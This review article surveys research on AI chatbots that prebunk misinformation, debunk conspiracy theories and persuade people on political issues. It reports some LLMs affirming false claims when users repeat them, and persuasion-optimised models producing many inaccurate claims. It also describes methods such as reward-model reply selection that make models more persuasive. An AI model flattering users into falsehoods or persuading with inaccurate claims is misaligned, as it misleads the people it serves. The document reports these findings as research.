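The chatbot has three "agents", or components with separate instructions. The first reads the user's message and checks whether it answers the question, goes off topic, shows frustration or tries to make the chatbot misbehave. The second tracks the script and decides whether to move on, repeat a question or ask a follow-up. The third writes the reply, using the prebunking article and facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The chatbot introduces each rumour, gives the arguments against it and asks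 for the user's reaction. This keeps the content close to the article's, so comparing the chatbot with the article mostly tests the effect of conversation.

Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points compared with the placebo. After reading the articles, the placebo group believed the rumours slightly more than at the start (up 0.19) and the prebunked group slightly less (down 0.13). The effect was about the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans, although Republicans started at about 7 on the scale and Democrats at about 2.5. When Linegar and colleagues surveyed 4,385 participants again after the election, the effect had shrunk to 0.20 points but was still significant.

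These effects are small, but the experiment was large, had an active placebo and took place during a real campaign. Its main weakness as a test of inoculation is that participants didn't rate the rumours between the prebunking and the hostile articles. The prebunking may have helped people resist the articles, or it may have lowered their belief beforehand. Many participants already half believed the rumours, so for them the prebunking was partly debunking.

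Prebunking also lowered participants' belief in rumours about the topic they hadn't discussed, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. However, participants read hostile articles only about their assigned topic, so the study didn't test whether they could withstand arguments they hadn't prepared for. It shows only that doubt about one kind of election rumour spread to a closely related kind. Because all the rumours were false, the study also can't show whether participants got better at telling true claims from false ones or just became more ready to reject any claim of a problem with an election.

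The experiment also measured trust in elections. Prebunking raised confidence in the accuracy of the national vote count by 0.16 points on a 0–10 scale, but did not significantly change confidence in the count of people's own ballots or those in their county. After the election, the gain had fallen to 0.08 points and was no longer significant. By then, Republicans' confidence had risen after their candidate won, by several times more than the effect of prebunking.

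### What a conversation adds

In a simple analysis, the article lowered belief in the assigned rumours by 0.66 points and the chatbot by about 0.29, the opposite of what Linegar and colleagues had predicted. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and only 624 people were in the article condition, so we can't conclude that articles work better. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that conversation makes prebunking more effective at reducing belief in rumours. On confidence in the national election, the estimate was higher for the chatbot (about 0.20 points, against 0.02 for the article), but that difference wasn't significant either.

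This may be partly because a conversation delivers its content only if the user keeps talking. About 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. Excluding them and people who spent less than five seconds on an article page raised the overall effect on rumours from 0.32 to 0.46 points. This result is less reliable than the main one because a smaller share of people engaged with the chatbot in the prebunking group (67%) than in the placebo group (71%), so excluding those who didn't engage partly undoes the random assignment.

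There are three main reasons to expect a conversation to help: it can adapt to what the person thinks, give them practice, and get them to come up with their own arguments. The election experiment mainly tested the value of adapting. Its chatbot answered questions and objections but supplied the refutations itself, so the inoculation was mostly passive.

Forty asks users to do the refuting, so MindFort is a better test of practice and of people's own arguments. The closest comparison is with the writing task, where people also produced refutations but without a partner. Forty's advantage over that task wasn't significant in the unadjusted test. The questionnaires showed no clear difference in how interesting or useful people found the lessons, although several participants praised the conversation in their written comments. MindFort also had no neutral chatbot as a control, so any benefit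 might come from talking about the topic and not from practising refutation.

A chatbot tutor should therefore have to outperform a written text, and texts are improving too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tests a short briefing on misinformation strategies, with no conversation. It compares the briefing directly with only one other defence, an accuracy prompt, so how the briefing would compare with a chatbot is unknown.

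How a chatbot talks to people may matter more than whether they use one. In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, a chatbot argued for the right answer with 67 participants in three sessions two weeks apart. Their accuracy in judging news rose by an average of 21 percentage points while they were talking to the chatbot. But when they judged new items straight after the conversation, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from failing to spot fabricated items.

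Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot. Their study can't establish this, because it had no control group that judged news for a month without AI. Boredom or tiredness could have caused some of the decline. So could harder items, because different sessions used different items and each person judged only a few. People's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The study found no sign that the chatbot had made people better at judging news, though it may not have made them worse.

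An exploratory analysis of the conversations suggests that asking guiding questions may work better. People whose chatbot did this tended to be better at spotting fabricated news unaided at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People whose chatbot gave away the answer at the beginning tended to be worse (−0.31). People may learn from guiding questions but not from being given the answer, or those who were already good at the task may have had conversations with more questions in them. While people had the chatbot's help, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, though not significantly so. If the pattern is real, a chatbot designed to get people to the right answer quickly would teach them poorly, and a better tutor would seem less helpful at first.

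### Practising against a simulated opponent

Most evidence on prebunking comes from static media such as posts and videos. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the lessons carry over to a conversation in which manipulative and helpful messages alternate and the person has to respond as it goes along. The attacks on MindFort and in the election experiment were written articles, so neither study tested whether people could resist a chatbot that argued back. LLMs let people practise in a setting closer to a live conversation.

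*Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of practice into a two-player game. In a fictional country with a new virus, an Influencer promotes a poorly tested traditional remedy and a Journalist tries to debunk the claims. Over four rounds, they write messages to five citizens played by GPT-4o, whose opinions shift in response. Players write their own arguments against an opponent who adapts, whereas in *Bad News* they choose from ready-made options.

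The 47 players scored higher on media literacy and on identifying misinformation after the game than before it. Everyone played, so there was no comparison group to show how much scores would have risen just from taking the test twice. The *Bad News* studies showed that such gains can be misleading. Using an LLM adds another problem, because players learn which arguments persuade GPT-4o's simulated citizens, and real people may react differently.

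Scams are a more practical test because they often take place over chat and the victim has something to lose. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 144 older adults in China written material about online fraud. One group only read it. The others also took one of three roles: chatting with an LLM that played a scammer, trying to talk an LLM "victim" out of falling for a scam, or reading a scam conversation between other people.

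People who faced the scammer or helped the victim were better at identifying signs of fraud than people who only read the material. Helpers also did better than observers, which is some evidence that producing one's own arguments helps. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by AARP, an American organisation for older people, in which advising others not to fall for telemarketing fraud made the advisers less susceptible to it. The same approach would be worth trying with misinformation, since a tutor that asks for help may avoid Forty's awkward switch from opponent to teacher.

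However, Deng and colleagues found no differences between the groups at a follow-up test. The main measure was recognition of warning signs, and as with the prebunking videos, better recognition doesn't necessarily change what people do. A fair test would expose people to a convincing scam some weeks later and see whether they complied, with safeguards so that nobody lost money.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) describes a tool for practising with simulated scam conversations, but its developers had not yet tested whether it helps people identify scams. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that telling people about AI's weaknesses isn't enough, and proposes teaching them by letting them experience its failures directly. That idea matters for any AI tutor, because someone who learns to trust a helpful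 chatbot may also trust a manipulative one.

### What sustained teaching can achieve

Almost all the lessons described so far lasted between a few minutes and a couple of hours. The best evidence that teaching can produce a more lasting and general skill comes from human teachers. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. The researchers worked with a state government agency to offer an official course of four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the control villages took classes in conversational English, so both groups got the same kind of attention.

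The course covered health misinformation, which has serious consequences in Bihar. In the control group, 55% of students believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. The course taught scientific facts about health and practical ways to check information, and encouraged students to see it as normal to challenge misinformation.

Students who took the course became 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true information from false. They also relied less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses and were better at judging sources (0.21 standard deviations each). The course had no overall effect on their willingness to act against misinformation.

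Four months after the course, Amar and colleagues surveyed 2,059 students again. The gain in discernment was still 0.26 standard deviations. The students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at telling true political news from false, though the course never discussed politics. This is much stronger evidence of a general skill than the spillover in the election experiment, because health and politics have little in common and the students had to judge true news as well as false. Their parents' discernment improved too, which suggests that students shared the lessons at home.

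These figures can't be compared with MindFort's points of certainty or the election study's rumour ratings. The Bihar study is still a useful benchmark because it tested people on new topics, with both true and false items, after a delay of months, and compared them with a control group that also received lessons. No chatbot tutor discussed here has passed a similar test.

The length of the course seems to have mattered. Amar and colleagues note that earlier studies in similar settings found no effect from shorter efforts, including an hour-long training session, face-to-face tips and an offline version of inoculation. But their course also differed in having an instructor with official backing, classmates to discuss things with and a message about social norms, and the experiment can't show which of these was essential.

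A chatbot might provide much of the same benefit if students learned mainly through repetition and practice, but the classroom would be harder to replace if they learned because a respected adult taught them alongside their friends. According to Schoenberger, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools to find out what makes such programmes work. It is also unclear how to teach adults who have left school. Chatbots are an obvious candidate because adults already use them, but finding out whether they work would require a trial that lasts months and gives people repeated lessons. Rani and colleagues' study came closest, with three 40-minute sessions, but its chatbot argued for answers instead of teaching people to find them.

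## AI conversations that correct false beliefs

Rani and colleagues adapted their chatbot's instructions from an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* tested only whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories they already believed, and the experiment made no attempt to teach. Much of the later research on AI and false beliefs uses the same method.

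### The 2024 experiment

Many psychologists thought that evidence doesn't easily change conspiracy believers' minds because the beliefs meet a need, such as for certainty or control. Costello and colleagues suspected that the evidence believers had been offered wasn't good enough. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and people may believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal can miss what convinced a particular person. An LLM can draw on information about almost any theory and respond to each person's reasons.

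Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at 50 or more. They then gave the model each person's explanation and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

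In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. Belief in the debunking group fell by about a fifth, and 27.4% of its members ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The second study found an effect of 12.3 points, and a supplementary study found 11.0 points among participants from a supplier known for less attentive respondents. Even belief in fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points. The effect was only 5.8 points for people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

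The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and two months. At two months, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, plus or minus about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Inoculation often fades within weeks, perhaps because people have to remember the argument when they face a new attack. Correction may last longer because people don't need to remember the argument against a belief they have already dropped.

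In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper. According to Phelan, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly.

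Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Most of the other replications share authors with the original, including the experiment in which Costello and colleagues had the same AI argue for and against conspiracy theories and found that debunking lowered belief by about 12 points.

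### Why the conversations work

The conversation might have worked because of its facts, its friendly tone, people's trust in AI, or the chance to argue back. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and 1,290 believers.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
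| None (the original method) | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

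This version built as much rapport as the original, so rapport alone had little effect. The version that only informed people built much less rapport but worked about as well as the original. When asked what had persuaded them, most participants whose belief had fallen mentioned facts, evidence and logic.

The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the total effect. Tone or framing could still matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the result doesn't show which of them people needed.

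The second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, tested whether people need a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the benefit apparently comes from a good answer to what the person believes, though the back-and-forth may add a little. This fits the election study in the previous section, where a chatbot did no better than an article at reducing belief in rumours.

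These conversations can also work when people don't see the AI as a special authority. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised by ScienceUpFirst in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. An AI wrote the messages in both cases, so the experiment didn't test real experts. In data pooled from three experiments, each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

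Politically charged beliefs seem to respond similarly. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested two chatbots on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One tailored its information to the person's claim, and the other also appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. The people who most firmly denied the election result changed the most, though they also had the most room to change.

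Correcting a belief can also reduce the prejudice attached to it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet debunk such theories. The experiment had 1,224 participants, who each believed one of the theories, according to Rand in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*. The conversation reduced that belief, and people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

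### Theories about events that have just happened

If chatbots correct false beliefs mainly by supplying facts, they should struggle in the days after a shocking event, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, first after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump, but somewhat more had come out about Kirk's killer.

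The researchers ran the Trump study 3 to 11 days after the shooting and the Kirk study 6 to 8 days after. They analysed 472 US adults in the first and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the event. They assigned half to discuss their theory with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

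The debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. It did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had explained little about it. In the Kirk study, it raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the pet debate, but not significantly more than the list of facts did.

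With little information available about the Trump shooting, Gemini's messages contained less evidence and reasoning than messages about older theories. They more often included reminders of how little was known, questions, and advice to rely on credible sources. In the Kirk study, where more information was available, Gemini's methods were similar to those used for older theories.

These results conflict with *Just the Facts* less than they first seem to. Pointing out that a theory has no evidence is also an argument, and the researchers counted it as one. The researchers also suggest that people give up new theories more easily because they haven't yet collected evidence for them or become attached to them. The effects were smaller than in 2024, but the shortage of facts may not be the reason, because the models, events and participants also differed.

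Costello and colleagues then checked whether the conversations protected people against the next theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52).

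The Kirk follow-up was a stronger test because the researchers had registered their analysis in advance and had more participants. They asked 872 of the believers about a deadly attack on a Michigan church that happened two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The debunking conversation barely changed conspiracy beliefs about the attack (0.5 points, not significant). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

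In a further analysis, people whose belief about Kirk changed more in the first session were less suspicious later. About 12% of the change carried over to the church attack and 19% to other theories. The researchers call this only suggestive, because something else could have affected both ratings. The surveys also measured only suspicion, so the results could reflect either better discernment or a general readiness to accept official accounts.

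### Vaccines and climate change

In the studies of unfolding events, AI conversations corrected false beliefs better than a list of facts did. Conversations about vaccines have not always worked better than written text, which in those studies is often a leaflet that health agencies wrote for that purpose.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents either had children who weren't vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers, or weren't sure whether their children were vaccinated. One group received no message. The other three spent at least three minutes reading government health materials, talking to GPT-4o with its usual long answers, or talking to GPT-4o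 with replies of up to three sentences. The researchers gave the model each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

Immediately afterwards, the government materials raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. The usual chatbot raised it by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the government materials still had an effect (0.17 standard deviations). None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the group that received no message.

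Sehgal and colleagues point out that the trial had fewer participants than planned and that 45 days may be too short for parents to arrange a vaccination. More people also dropped out of the chatbot groups. Even so, the results don't support replacing a good leaflet with a short chat.

Other trials have been more favourable to chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than an official brochure did. However, parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. In a trial in Chinese schools, parents who could use an LLM chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain HPV vaccination. That is a better measure than intention, but the comparison group received nothing, so a leaflet might have helped too.

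Leaflets may do well here because parents tend to hesitate for a few reasons that health agencies already know how to answer. Conspiracy believers make a much wider range of claims, so an AI's ability to answer each one is more useful. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found its answers depended mainly on their own views and backgrounds. Credibility was higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, were younger, or were familiar with ChatGPT. The people most in need of correction may therefore be the least inclined to accept it. But Wang measured credibility, and the conspiracy experiments show that an AI can change the minds of people who don't much trust it.

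### Objections and replies

Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were more educated and less religious than the US population, and that the most committed believers may be missing. They respond that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that relatively few left when they found out. This addresses who joins a study, but payment also keeps people in the conversation, and they might not talk to a debunking bot unpaid. Even with payment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation in the Trump study, compared with 3 in the debate about pets. The effect remained when the researchers counted the dropouts as unchanged.

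Participants might also report a lower belief just to please the researchers. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found little of this in anonymous online experiments, and that people would be unlikely to keep it up one or two months later. *Just the Facts* provides another reason to doubt it. Participants who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds knew which answer would please the researchers, yet their belief fell no further than other participants' did. The warning could also have made them more resistant, so this isn't conclusive. A bigger problem with self-report is that people may change their answers without changing their behaviour, as the HPV trial showed.

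Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that before-and-after ratings show little about how persuasion happens. They studied transcripts from the 2024 experiment and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some treated the chatbot as gullible, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist. This could happen to a minority even when average belief falls a lot. The transcripts can't establish whether it did, because they don't show what those people would have believed without the conversation.

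The AI can also be wrong. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims from the 2024 experiment true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. That is a very good record, but many of the theories were old and well documented. In the Kirk study, Gemini wrongly told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered. Before their experiment, Rani and colleagues removed 6 of 55 news items that their system had misjudged, so their participants never saw mistakes that an ordinary user would have seen.

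A user may also get a model to affirm a false claim by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which someone repeatedly made the same false statement to seven LLMs. Between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed it, depending on the model. The debunking chatbots had an advantage here because the researchers had told them which side to argue. The same instruction would be a liability if a conspiracy turned out to be real. Costello and colleagues accept that this could happen with an unfolding event, and hope that debunking would then fail.

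### A better belief without a better defence

An AI can fully correct a person's false belief and still leave them as easy to mislead as before. In the 2024 experiment, the AI found the evidence, chose what was relevant and explained why the theory failed, so the participant only had to follow the argument. Users of a tutor such as Forty do much of that work themselves.

The evidence that correcting one false belief protects people more widely is weak. After the 2024 conversations, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, far less than belief in the one discussed. Rani and colleagues used the same persuasive approach in a month-long study and found no lasting gain in skill.

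Being corrected by a chatbot may also teach people to trust claims that sound right. A debunking chatbot persuades with specific facts that most people can't check during an eight-minute conversation, so they have to judge whether the facts sound right, and a manipulative chatbot can make false ones sound right too. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify its answers made them more sceptical. A debunking chatbot could ask users to check one of its claims before moving on, but none of the debunking experiments here tested whether that would help them with the next false claim.

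## How persuasive AI is and why

AI can use specific facts to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and it can also use facts to change their political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an LLM instructed to persuade them of it. They could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

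A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and one from the newer GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations moved opinions 2.9 points more than the message did for GPT-4o, and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5. In the election-rumour trial, a prebunking chatbot did no better than an article. Conversation may help a persuader more than a tutor, but the prebunking chatbot followed a script, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could improvise.

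A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The corrections to conspiracy beliefs described in the previous section lasted much better, with almost no rebound after two months. People may return to their old political opinions faster because they keep hearing arguments from both sides.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared four ways of making LLMs more persuasive. They tried larger models, whose initial training had used more computing power. They added a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the LLM drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They told the LLMs to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts and evidence. Finally, they personalised the conversations by giving the LLM the participant's initial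 views and, in some versions, details such as age and political party.

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect, with the starting effects Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the *Science* version of the study.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
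| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend line across all the models. Among commercial models, the developer's later training mattered more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. The trend line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers can't tell what made the newer version more persuasive, because outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained it.

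The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so cheap systems might become very persuasive. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so the complete system was larger than the Llama model alone. Training models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which wasn't significant.

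The LLMs were less persuasive when told to use some well-known techniques than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The techniques included moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on questions and sympathetic listening.

The small gain from personalisation suggests that much the same arguments work on most people. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people changed their opinions more if they trusted LLMs more, or were more agreeable and extraverted. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be true, because personalisation helps only if people need different arguments, and some people may simply be easier to persuade with the same ones.

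Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, its effect was about 26 points.

### More claims, more errors

The most persuasive combination was also less accurate than average. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

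An LLM with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. When the newer model was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 points.

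The false claims themselves may not have persuaded anyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model may make more errors when it has to keep producing claims even after it runs out of good ones. This is still bad for listeners, who pick up falsehoods from an AI that nobody told to lie. Costello and colleagues found that an AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to.

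### Voters and campaign adverts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Opinions about policies may be easier to change than opinions about candidates.

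The researchers also tested the chatbot's persuasiveness on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the chatbot moved sceptics of the measure by nearly 15 points. Its persuasive effect fell by more than half when it couldn't use facts. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in the models' knowledge can cause chatbots to spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when they are instructed to be truthful.

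Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared LLMs with real campaign adverts in two experiments with 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, so their percentage points aren't comparable with points on an agreement scale.

In the first experiment, LLMs argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 after a campaign video of up to a minute. The same LLMs argued against a $15 minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated from an earlier experiment that a video making the same case raised it by 5.9 points. The conversations lasted about seven exchanges, so people got much more argument from the LLMs than from the videos. An LLM might persuade people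 no better than a video in the same amount of time.

In the second experiment, the LLM always argued against the participant's existing view. After allowing for changes in a placebo group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These overall figures have wide margins of error, but the ranking was the same on both issues. The gap was clearest on the minimum wage, where Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7. The models almost never refused. Claude did once, and discussed both sides instead.

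All four models changed people's views more when arguing for the two policies, the more left-wing position, than when arguing against them. But each side's arguments went to different people, and opponents of the policies may just have been easier to persuade than supporters, so this doesn't show that LLMs are better at left-wing arguments.

### A contest with expert persuaders

A campaign could also hire skilled people to argue with voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

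The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professional canvassers and world champion debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

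| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human persuader belonged to.

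Next, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

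Limiting the AI to human speed and message length did close the gap with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. Before the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds.

The rules may have held back the human persuaders a little, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

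In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, mostly about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Like inoculation, persuasion seems to fade if nobody repeats it. A single conversation months before an election would therefore change few votes, but a chatbot that people use every week would have many more chances to persuade them. The researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations would last longer or add up.

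### From opinions to actions

Someone can move ten points on an opinion scale without acting any differently. To test whether persuasion changes behavior, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

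People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also easier than making a monthly donation from a bank account.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs encourage UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

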